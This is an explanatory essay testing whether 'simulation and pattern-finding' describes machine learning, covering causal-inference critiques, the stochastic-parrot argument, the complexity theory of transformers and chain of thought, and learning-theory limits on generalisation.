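# What machine learning computes, and whether "simulation and pattern-finding" describes it

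## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their behaviour from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It is used in chatbots, face recognition and the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. According to a common account, here called the two-part description, machine learning does two things: it tries out strategies in simulated environments, and it extracts patterns from data. People who hold this view tend to say that machine learning "just" or "only" does these things, and many also say what such systems will never be able to do.

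"Simulation and pattern-finding" is a roughly accurate summary of how engineers train these systems. It is much less obvious that it also describes what the systems compute after training, or the limits of their abilities. Separating these questions requires some vocabulary.

### Training a network

Most current systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise.

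Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones. If f_θ stands for the network with parameters θ, and the training data consist of n inputs x_i with wanted outputs y_i, then

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where ℓ is the penalty on a single example. Gradient descent is the method for lowering L. Calculus gives the gradient ∇L, which records for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Every parameter then moves a small step the other way:

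θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

with η as the step size. In practice software estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent) and repeats the step a great many times. The procedure rewards any change that lowers the loss and leaves open by what method the network gets there.

A language model's training examples come from text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 1 in 2, and 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. This stage, called pretraining, is the first and largest stage of making a language model. To write something, the finished model picks a token from the distribution it computes, adds it to the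 text and runs again. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that critics conflate two senses of "next-token prediction". In pretraining the network always continues genuine text, while in use it continues text that it has partly written itself, so a weakness in one setting need not be a weakness in the other.

Reinforcement learning works from reward instead of a stock of right answers. The learner has a policy, a rule π_θ(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. It acts in an environment, which may be a game, a program or a machine in the world, and the environment responds with a new situation and sometimes with a reward. In the simplest version the update is

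θ ← θ + ηR∇log π_θ(a|s),

so that an action followed by a high reward R becomes more likely the next time a similar situation comes up. The wanted action appears nowhere in the data. The learner has to stumble on it.

The two-part description closely follows this division of methods, and specialists divide the field's history in much the same way. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe an "era of simulation", in which reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, Go, Atari games and manipulating a Rubik's cube, followed by an "era of human data", in which networks learned from huge collections of text. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* gives AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, as the emblem of the first era and the language model GPT-3 as the start of the second. According to Silver and Sutton, agents trained in simulation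 never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones, while agents trained on human text lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect a third era in which agents learn from their own experience in the world.

Even at this level, the two-part description is slightly too simple. An environment does not have to be simulated. Silver and Sutton's examples include agents that operate ordinary computers, telescopes and laboratory equipment. Engineers also commonly combine the methods, pretraining a model on text and then training it further by reinforcement. In one widespread variant, the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's answers, which are neither a simulated world nor a dataset in the usual sense.

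### Curve fitting, statistical inference and parrots

The most exact version of the claim comes from Judea Pearl, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who built much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can infer from one observation about another, as when a shop notices that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y|x), the probability of y given that we see x. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if we acted, written P(y|do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him. We cannot answer a question at one level using only information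 from lower levels, however much of it we have.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that half of all patients with some disease have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Among those who take it, half of the severe and nine tenths of the mild patients recover. The records then show that 58 per cent of drug-takers recover, because most of them had the severe form. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 70 per cent would recover. Pearl's formula, P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z)P(z), gives this second figure by weighting each group z by its share of all patients instead of its share of drug-takers. The formula is right here only if severity influenced the prescription. It would be wrong if the drug influenced severity, and the records alone may fit both possibilities equally well.

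Pearl placed deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) at the level of association, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". His argument applies whatever the loss, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside the data, stays at this bottom level. He also said that such systems could not answer questions about new interventions, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?"

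Five years later Pearl took back much of this. Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether the verdict of their joint book still held after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may report on interventions and counterfactuals. After some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly answered whether a prisoner would have died if one of two riflemen had not fired. Pearl still denied that it had a causal model, and expected it to need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculation with the same structure. He put reinforcement learning at level "one and three-fourths", since a chess program tries interventions but, he said, can infer nothing about a move it has not tried. Taken literally, that last remark fits a table of moves better than a network, which assigns values to new positions too.

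The mathematics still holds, but it was wrong to assume that a language model's data are observations of the kind the theorem covers. Wu and Yu argue something similar in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*. They think models such as GPT-4 falsified Pearl's critique of AI, but that his causal theory is still valuable, including as something to build into machines. Pearl remains sceptical about where language models lead. In the podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he and Sam Harris discussed why these models will not produce artificial general intelligence.

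In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow (2020) states the popular version of the claim plainly. He describes machine learning as a "statistical inference tool" that uncovers correlations in training data. For example, a phone suggests "darling" after "hey" because its owner usually types that. He also calls the technique "theory-free". A doorbell camera that has learned the geometry of faces, but not what a face is, will report a face in melting snow. He concludes that improving statistical inference will never lead to comprehension, just as better metal-beating would never have given blacksmiths a reliable combustion engine.

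The phone example is convincing partly because it is so simple. The program learns by counting which word follows which, and then it only looks things up in the resulting table, so anyone who knows how it learned knows what it does. We can't infer what a network with billions of parameters does from how it learned alone, so the example does not help us decide whether the analogy holds.

A third version of the claim is about language. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) starts from the view that a language pairs forms with meanings. It argues that a language model has no access to meanings because its training data contain only forms, and that the model therefore produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic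 forms" according to how those forms combine in the training data. It attributes the coherence people find in the output to readers, who are used to interpreting language as the work of someone who means something by it.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues had some evidence as well as an argument. Language models of the time did well on tests of understanding, but other researchers had shown, by removing accidental cues from the test questions, how much the models relied on those cues. That is good evidence about those models on those tests. The denial of any "model of the world" goes further because it is about the inside of the network, and Bender and her colleagues derive it from what the training data lacked.

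Scott Alexander objected to this kind of step in 2021, in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering readers who thought that algorithms were too narrow ever to amount to much. He asked them to imagine a program that learns Go by repeatedly playing itself, which "started out as a learning algorithm, but ended up as a Go-playing algorithm". He suspected that people who call algorithms stupid are thinking of the finished product, or of something cruder, like a formula that decides parole by adding up the seriousness of the crime and the age of the offender. Unlike the parole formula, the learning algorithm can be applied to other games, as DeepMind found when AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go. Alexander granted that it could not learn to invent rockets, because it can't practise that by playing against itself.

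He returned to the point in 2026, writing about language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction. Likewise, a network trained to predict tokens may reach its prediction by any steps that work. So the fact that a network was trained to predict doesn't imply that it only shuffles word statistics. The comparison doesn't show which steps the network uses, though. It might have learned the rules of arithmetic or a large collection of half-reliable shortcuts, since gradient descent can produce either if it lowers the loss.

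### Three readings

So the sentence "machine learning just simulates strategies and finds patterns" can carry at least three claims.

One reading of the claim is about the training signal: engineers score networks on predicting data or on earning reward. This is true apart from the untidy cases above, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies it.

If the claim is about the learned computation, it means that the trained network works by retrieving and recombining associations picked up from the data. The parrot image is a claim of this sort. Such a claim may be true of some networks but not others, or true of a single network only on some questions.

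If "simulation and pattern-finding" is a claim about limits, it means that no machine learning system will ever do certain things. Testing that claim requires specifying what "system" includes. A single pass through a network produces one token, but the whole system that people use may also write out intermediate steps and read them back, run programs, search among candidate answers and pass them to a checker. A proof that the network cannot do something in one pass does not rule out the whole system doing it.

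Doctorow's column moves from the training signal to the limits in a few paragraphs. Pearl does this more carefully, using a theorem to connect the two, though the theorem turned out to need a premise about the data. Saba's *Machine Learning*, a blog post for the Communications of the ACM, covers both halves of the two-part description at once. He argues that a system is good only for "finding patterns in data" and for minor skills, whether it learns from labelled data or from reward. He says it cannot learn universal truths, such as that "larger than" is transitive (if a is larger than b, and b than c, then a is larger than c), because learning with zero error would take infinitely many examples.

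Saba confuses being right with being guaranteed to be right. A thousand comparisons cannot guarantee that a relation is transitive everywhere, but a learner trained on them may still have learned exactly the transitive rule, in which case it makes no errors. Researchers can examine networks to find out whether they learn such rules, and to check Saba's further objection that neural networks do not admit the symbolic structures those rules need.

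### Two senses of "pattern"

The word "pattern" is as problematic as "just", since it can have two meanings. The narrow one is a statistical association between features in the training data, such as "hey" with "darling", or two eyes and a nose with a face. The broad one is any regularity that some program could express.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually speak of pattern matching without defining it and diagnose it after the fact. They offer a definition specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a learner might be trained on inputs of three tokens, each with one correct output. If the openings "a b" and "c d" always lead to the same output in the training data when the same third token follows, the learner has grounds to treat them as interchangeable. If it has also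 seen the output for "a b g", it can predict the output for "c d g" without having seen that input.

More exactly, two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and the outputs agree in every shared context. The coverage of a data set is the set of inputs a learner can reach from the training inputs by repeatedly substituting equivalent fragments. Under this definition, pattern matching is generalisation inside the coverage, and a correct answer outside it must come from some other process or from luck. Coverage depends only on the data, so a researcher can work out in advance which test inputs it includes.

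To test this, Chang and colleagues filled two tables at random, using a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The first table mapped the first two input tokens to a hidden intermediate token, and the second mapped that token and the third input token to the output. They trained a small transformer, the design behind current language models, on 10,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs. Inside the coverage, accuracy rose sooner and higher where more contexts supported the substitution. A single supporting context was often not enough in practice, even after very long training. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50.

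That last figure reflects the use of random tables rather than a limit of transformers. No learner, human or machine, could work out a random entry that the training data never revealed. Chang and colleagues chose random tables to remove every route to a right answer other than observed substitutions. If the tables were replaced with addition modulo 50, and the training data never had the number 17 in first position, every input starting with 17 would be outside the coverage, because no observed substitution leads there. But a learner that had worked out that the task is addition would still get those inputs right. The narrow sense of "pattern" therefore yields a prediction that an experiment can contradict.

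In the broad sense of "pattern", a network that performs any task a computer can carry out has found a pattern. Let f be the function from the task's inputs to its correct outputs. Some program computes f, so the rule "the output is f of the input" is a regularity that a program can express, and that makes it a pattern. This holds for sorting a list, checking a proof and planning a journey. It also holds for failures, because some program can produce any finite record of answers, even random ones, if only by storing the record. The broad sense excludes only tasks that no program can perform, with or without learning, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

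In the broad sense of "pattern", saying that machine learning only finds patterns means that it only does what computers can do. Silver and Sutton describe a language model that writes out its steps as, conceptually, a universal computer, able to run any algorithm by adding tokens to its own text. If they are right, "pattern" in the broad sense covers everything such a model could do. Some researchers regard training as a search for programs, a hypothesis in learning theory that they intend as praise.

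Philosophers have made the same complaint about related phrases. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system cannot have some capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. A lower-level description can be accurate without settling whether the system has the capacity. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a behavioural study of three language models, responds to the objection that its results are unsurprising because the models only predict tokens by pointing out that the three models behaved differently. All of them predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference.

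None of this proves that the models have the disputed capacities, because an empty description is not evidence for or against them. Defenders of the deflating phrases can fairly answer that they serve as a warning, since people do read intention into fluent text, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues pointed out. But the warning has content only if "pattern" means something narrower than "whatever the machine does". Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quotes Shanahan, who favours the next-token description, as saying that next-token prediction is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". Once that is granted, we can no longer use "next-token prediction" to tell which problems a model will fail.

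"Simulation" also has two meanings. In the two-part description, it refers to software outside the network, such as the chess board or physics engine in which a policy practises. But a trained network might also simulate internally, using a representation of the state and rules of whatever produced its data to work out consequences. Researchers call this representation a world model. Whether a network has and uses one is a question about its learned computation, and it applies even to networks that never practised in a simulator.

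### What would count against each reading

The claim about the training signal would be false for a network whose abilities came from another source, such as rules that engineers wrote into its parameters by hand. A network that learned by acting in the real world would be evidence against using the word "simulated". Such cases can be settled with records of how companies train their systems, and they are not very important.

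Strong evidence against the claim about the learned computation, in the narrow sense, would be accuracy well above chance on inputs that a network could not handle by substituting familiar fragments. Researchers can list those inputs for a small network with a known training set, but not for a model trained on much of the internet, so they test such a model on newly invented problems or on old ones with the surface details changed. If accuracy collapses when names and numbers change but the underlying rule stays the same, that supports the narrow reading. Researchers can also look inside the network for a quantity that represents a step of the rule, alter it, and check whether the output changes as the rule requires. Since a network may use a rule for one task and shortcuts for another, a result either way holds only for the task tested.

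The claim about limits can be tested only if its defender names beforehand a task that machine learning cannot do. Pearl did this, and a system would count against him if it gave sound answers about interventions absent from its data, or applied the logic of the firing squad to inoculation without being prompted. Saba's version would be refuted by a learned system that applies transitivity without error to objects and relations it has never encountered. Doctorow's "comprehension" is harder to test because he doesn't say what a system would have to do to show it, and until someone does, no achievement by a machine can contradict him. One system's failure at a task is weak evidence that every system of its kind must fail. If a model succeeds with the help of a search procedure and a proof checker, its success refutes a limit on the combined system but doesn't show what the network alone can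 do.

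## What complexity theory says a transformer can compute

Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. Researchers can use it to identify, in advance, a task that a network of a given design cannot perform, which most sceptics do not do. What a transformer can compute depends on whether it has to answer at once or may write out intermediate steps first.

### One pass resembles a shallow circuit

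A transformer represents each token as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions in the text. The layer computes a score for each pair of positions,

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that it derives from positions i and j. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1, with much more weight on the higher scores. Position i then receives an average of the contents of the other positions under those weights. A small network finishes the layer by processing every position separately. All positions go through a layer together, so a longer text means more calculations side by side but no more calculations in sequence.

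A logic circuit of fixed depth has the same shape. It consists of gates that each compute a simple function of their inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input gets, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The smaller class AC0 is defined the same way but without majority gates.

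Theorists place transformers in TC0 by building a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and joining the circuits together, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Because the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit has constant depth. It uses majority gates because attention averages many numbers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes the limit to engineers' decision to build networks that run in parallel, and argues that any equally parallel design will probably face similar restrictions.

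The proof needs an assumption about precision, usually that each number has about log n bits for an input of n tokens. That is just enough to count positions (20 bits for a million tokens). *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. With a fixed number of bits, transformers become weaker. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single pass then stays within AC0, where no circuit can tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Its proof assumes rounding after every addition, as in real hardware, while most earlier proofs assumed rounding only once, at the end of a sum.

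TC0 still includes sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues also showed that single-pass transformers with log n bits can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors can lengthen with the input. None of this contradicts the universal approximation theorem, that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, because the theorem allows the network to grow with the difficulty of the task. How much it must grow depends partly on the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) convert a circuit into a network gate by gate, so a short calculation yields a small network.

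### Five cups

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example of a task that seems to lie outside TC0. Five cups in a row hide balls A to E, and someone swaps pairs of cups. If the swaps are positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, the row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so ball E ends up third. Three swaps are easy to follow, but the theoretical question is whether one network can track the balls correctly through a list of swaps of any length.

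Counting doesn't help, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two in the opposite order gives EBADC instead of CBEDA. Mathematicians can break the arrangements of four or fewer cups into simpler parts for which counting is enough, but they can't do this with five cups.

The best reason to think that no fixed-depth circuit can follow the cups is a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s. It concerns NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow like log n. Barrington showed that a fixed-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five objects. So if fixed-depth circuits could follow the cups, they could solve every problem in NC1, including working out whether a long logical formula is true, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

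Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues note that no problem solvable in polynomial time has been proved to lie outside TC0, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still list the question as open. The claim that a transformer cannot follow five cups in one pass therefore depends on the assumption that the classes differ.

The result also concerns lists of unlimited length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, doubling the number of swaps combined with each layer. Ten layers would cover about a thousand swaps and twenty about a million. In principle, a large model has enough layers for any list a person is likely to type.

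Training doesn't necessarily find that solution. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on a close relative of the cups problem and found that the number of layers needed for over 90 per cent accuracy rose with the length of the sequence. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, needed only one layer at every length. So the limit applies to highly parallel networks, not to machine learning in general. Their paper also shows how to write the swaps as chess moves, so following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move is just as hard in the worst case.

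### Writing the arrangement down

Chain of thought removes the difficulty if the model writes the new arrangement after each swap. Each new line then depends only on the last arrangement and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case and does not grow with the list of swaps. Attention fetches the last arrangement and the next swap, and the small network at the end of the layer looks up the result. Each written line becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so a thousand lines give a thousand passes in sequence.

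Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with small transformers. Without chain of thought, accuracy on five-object rearrangements mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The networks that used chain of thought solved the task. To check whether they did better only because the intermediate arrangements gave them more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same arrangements without feeding them back in as input. That group also failed to solve the task, so the improvement came from feeding the arrangements back in.

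*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports a similar result for video. A three-billion-parameter model trained on 500 synthetic videos of a cups game, with only the final answer as the target, struggled to learn the task.

### From automata to Turing machines

The method used for the cups works for any step-by-step procedure whose steps are simple enough. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of steps it writes. About log n steps add little. A number of steps proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states, such as the cups. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary computers can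 solve in polynomial time.

In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a finite controller reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Because a transformer has no tape, it writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the controller's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer uses attention to add up all past moves, which gives the position, and then to look up the symbol last written there.

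The construction needs precise retrieval, which is hard to get from softmax because softmax always gives some weight to every position. Theorists therefore often assume "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score or divides it equally among those that tie. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note that all earlier proofs that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning able to compute whatever any Turing machine can, relied on hard attention. They proved Turing completeness for softmax attention by imitating a machine that stores its data in counters instead of on a tape, which suits a network that is good at counting. Their networks need information about the distances between tokens, without which they cannot recognise palindromes.

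| Steps written before answering | Problems within reach | Assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | About log n bits; softmax or averaging hard attention | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| None, or about log n | At most AC0 | Fixed number of bits; rounding after every operation | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Proportional to n | All finite automata, and some harder problems | About log n bits; averaging hard attention; modified normalisation | Merrill and Sabharwal |
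| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | As above, and no position may attend to itself | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Every problem with polynomial-size circuits | Fixed number of bits; softmax; a different network allowed for each input length | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute | About log n bits; softmax with scores multiplied by log n; relative positions | Jiang and colleagues |

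What a transformer can compute depends heavily on the assumptions. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original design, in which one half reads the input and the other writes the output, with a fixed number of bits and no information about token positions. Such a network remains very weak even when it generates token by token. It can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether it contains more of one token than of another. If its output never ends, it eventually repeats in a loop. Other proofs keep the precision low but need another resource to grow. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the running time.

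### One fixed network, and a network with a memory

A Turing machine is a single device that handles inputs of every length, and a language model is also a single network. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that one fixed transformer can be Turing-complete if its context window (the text it can take in at once) can grow. The window has to grow with the memory the task requires, not with its running time. The same network can then compute any computable function if the prompt describes the right Turing machine.

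Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a negative answer with a different model. They use the method of encoding positions that is common in practice, and with finite precision the codes start to repeat as the text gets longer. Unlimited precision does not rescue the network entirely. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last changes the output by at most

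C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the network. This goes to zero as n grows, so no fixed network can do arithmetic on expressions of every length while keeping a given margin between the right token and its rivals. Jiang and colleagues avoid such dilution by multiplying the attention scores by log n, which sharpens attention as the text gets longer.

Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent does not have this problem. Their agent runs in a loop and consists of finite-precision transformers that decide and execute, simple tools, and an external memory. For every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that computes the same thing. This is not very surprising, since a finite controller with unlimited storage is more or less a Turing machine. But this design is closer to the systems people use than a single endless chain of thought is. Real agents have limited memory, but so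 do laptops, which we still consider general-purpose computers.

### Parity, or what training finds

All these constructions use network parameters chosen by hand. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but cautions that training would not necessarily produce that transformer.

Parity shows the difference between learning a task at a fixed length and learning a rule from short strings that also works on long ones. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a light switch that every 1 flips. Parity is in TC0, and a single layer was enough when Li, Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each length. The best available guide to when transformers learn rules that also work on longer strings is C-RASP, a small programming language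 for counting tokens and comparing the counts. If a task can be written in C-RASP, theory and experiments both give grounds for expecting a transformer trained on short inputs to handle longer ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that parity cannot be written in C-RASP without chain of thought.

The formula for the influence of one token suggests why parity is difficult. Flipping any single bit reverses the correct answer, but in one pass the effect of a single bit on the output fades as the string gets longer, so the margin between "odd" and "even" shrinks. With chain of thought, the model only has to write the running parity after each bit. For 0011 it writes 0, 0, 1, 0, and each step depends on just two bits. Jiang and colleagues give a C-RASP program that solves parity with chain of thought. They also prove that an idealised procedure that prefers small, simple networks can learn everything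 expressible in this extended language from short examples, but the proof does not cover gradient descent.

Huang, Wen and colleagues closed part of that gap in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). They studied a one-layer transformer with softmax attention on puzzles where a series of actions changes a state. The training examples included the intermediate states. Earlier proofs about training by gradient descent had covered only tasks inside TC0, such as parity. They proved that gradient descent finds parameters that solve the puzzles step by step, including puzzles as hard as the five cups. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve puzzles that hard at every length in one pass.

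How far the learned method extends to longer problems depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, training on short problems carries over to much longer ones. If many actions do, it carries over only to problems longer by a constant factor, because irrelevant actions that would have had the same effect take up some of the model's attention. The cup task is of the first kind if the model writes down the whole row each time, since exactly one rearrangement leads from one row to another. It is of the second kind if the model writes only the position of ball E, since 24 of the 120 rearrangements would take the ball from second place to fourth. Huang and colleagues proved that on the second kind of task the model can still improve by training on its own solutions, doubling the length it can handle at each round until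 it reaches the maximum that their setting allows.

This guarantee about training applies only to a tiny network and an artificial puzzle, with correct intermediate steps supplied at the start. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a large language model trained on ordinary text.

### Bounds that lost their support

Some published limits on transformers depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger version, SETH. Both concern how long it takes to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of logical conditions. The first hypothesis held that when each condition involves three variables, the time must grow exponentially with n. SETH held that, for longer conditions, no method is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the first hypothesis in October 2026, which also refuted SETH.

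*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that computing attention takes time proportional to the square of the text's length "unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false". SETH is false, so the theorem no longer gives a limit. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) argued from SETH that designs faster than this cannot do certain tasks, and those results have lost their support too. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) shows that there is essentially no faster way to run a transformer with short vectors than to compute each attention step separately, but it assumes a hypothesis that follows from SETH. The refutation of SETH removes one reason to believe that hypothesis but does not show that it is false.

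Computing attention exactly may still take quadratic time, but these proofs no longer show that it does. The refutation also did not make every hard problem easier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that the new algorithms do not clearly apply to, in most cases because the solution has to form a connected whole. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the episode is a reason to seek bounds that rest on no hypothesis, which researchers can so far prove only for restricted kinds of machine.

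The main results about transformers still hold. The proofs that place them in TC0 and AC0, and the constructions with chain of thought, need no unproved hypothesis. Only the step from "within TC0" to "unable to follow five cups" needs one, that TC0 and NC1 differ, which the refutation doesn't affect. The refutation overturned limits on how fast a computer can run a transformer, not on which problems a transformer can solve.

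### What this means for "just patterns"

A transformer's design does not limit it to patterns in the narrow sense. With suitable parameters, it can compute the earlier example of addition modulo 50 in a single pass, even for inputs that can't be handled by substituting familiar fragments, and with enough written steps it can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. These theorems support Silver and Sutton's remark that a language model writing out its steps is conceptually a universal computer.

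However, a universal computer can also run a bad program. A transformer can have parameters that make it add correctly, or parameters that make it look up word pairs like the phone keyboard in Doctorow's example. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that an upper bound applies to every network of a given design, and so limits what training can produce, whereas a construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) derives exact bounds on the number of written steps for multiplication, but states that they "do not quantify the reasoning requirements of deployed systems".

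In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied which methods training produces by training language models to follow rearrangements without chain of thought, then reading and altering their internal values. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in ever longer stretches, as in the doubling method. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a less reliable version of the same method to choose among the rest. Neither group went through the list one item at a time. The method learned varied between training runs, and some of the models that used the second method did worse on long sequences. Both methods are well within what a transformer can express, so no theorem about the design could have predicted which one a particular model would use.

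## What learning theory says about generalisation and new information

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that asks when a rule fitted to some examples will also work on others. A very small case shows the difficulty. Suppose a learner must work out a function that takes three bits, a, b and c, and returns one bit. There are eight possible inputs, and the training data cover five of them: 000 and 111 give 0, while 001, 010 and 100 give 1. The inputs 011, 101 and 110 never appear. Each of them could give 0 or 1, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions fit the data perfectly. Here are four of the eight (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1):

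| Rule | 011 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one bit is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bits are not all the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a XOR (b OR c) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b XOR (a OR c) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Exactly one bit is 1" and "the bits are not all the same" are about equally natural descriptions of the data, and they disagree on every missing input. For each missing input, four of the eight functions give 0 and four give 1, so if all eight are equally likely, no way of guessing beats a coin toss. A learner that does better must favour some functions over others for reasons that don't come from the data, a preference called its inductive bias.

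The number of candidates grows quickly. With ten-bit inputs, nearly 17 million functions still fit when the outputs for all but 24 of the 1,024 possible inputs are known. So "it finds the pattern in the data" is an incomplete description of any learner, because many patterns fit the data and the learner's outputs on new inputs depend on which one it selects.

### The universal approximation theorem

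People sometimes explain the success of neural networks by saying that they can represent anything, and cite the universal approximation theorem. The theorem is about networks with a single hidden layer, which have the form

g(x) = C σ(Ax + b),

where A, b and C contain the parameters and σ is the non-linear step. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0. If σ is continuous but not a polynomial, and the layer can be as wide as necessary, then some choice of parameters keeps g within ε of f throughout the region.

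In the three-bit case, the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists for each of the eight functions, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. It doesn't involve training data or gradient descent, and polynomials can also approximate every continuous function.

The theorem also allows enormous networks. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cites a lower bound on their size. Any continuous method needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters to approximate arbitrary smooth functions of d variables to within ε, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, each extra variable multiplies the requirement by ten. Functions of ten variables require about ten billion parameters, and functions of a million-pixel picture require a number of parameters about a million digits long.

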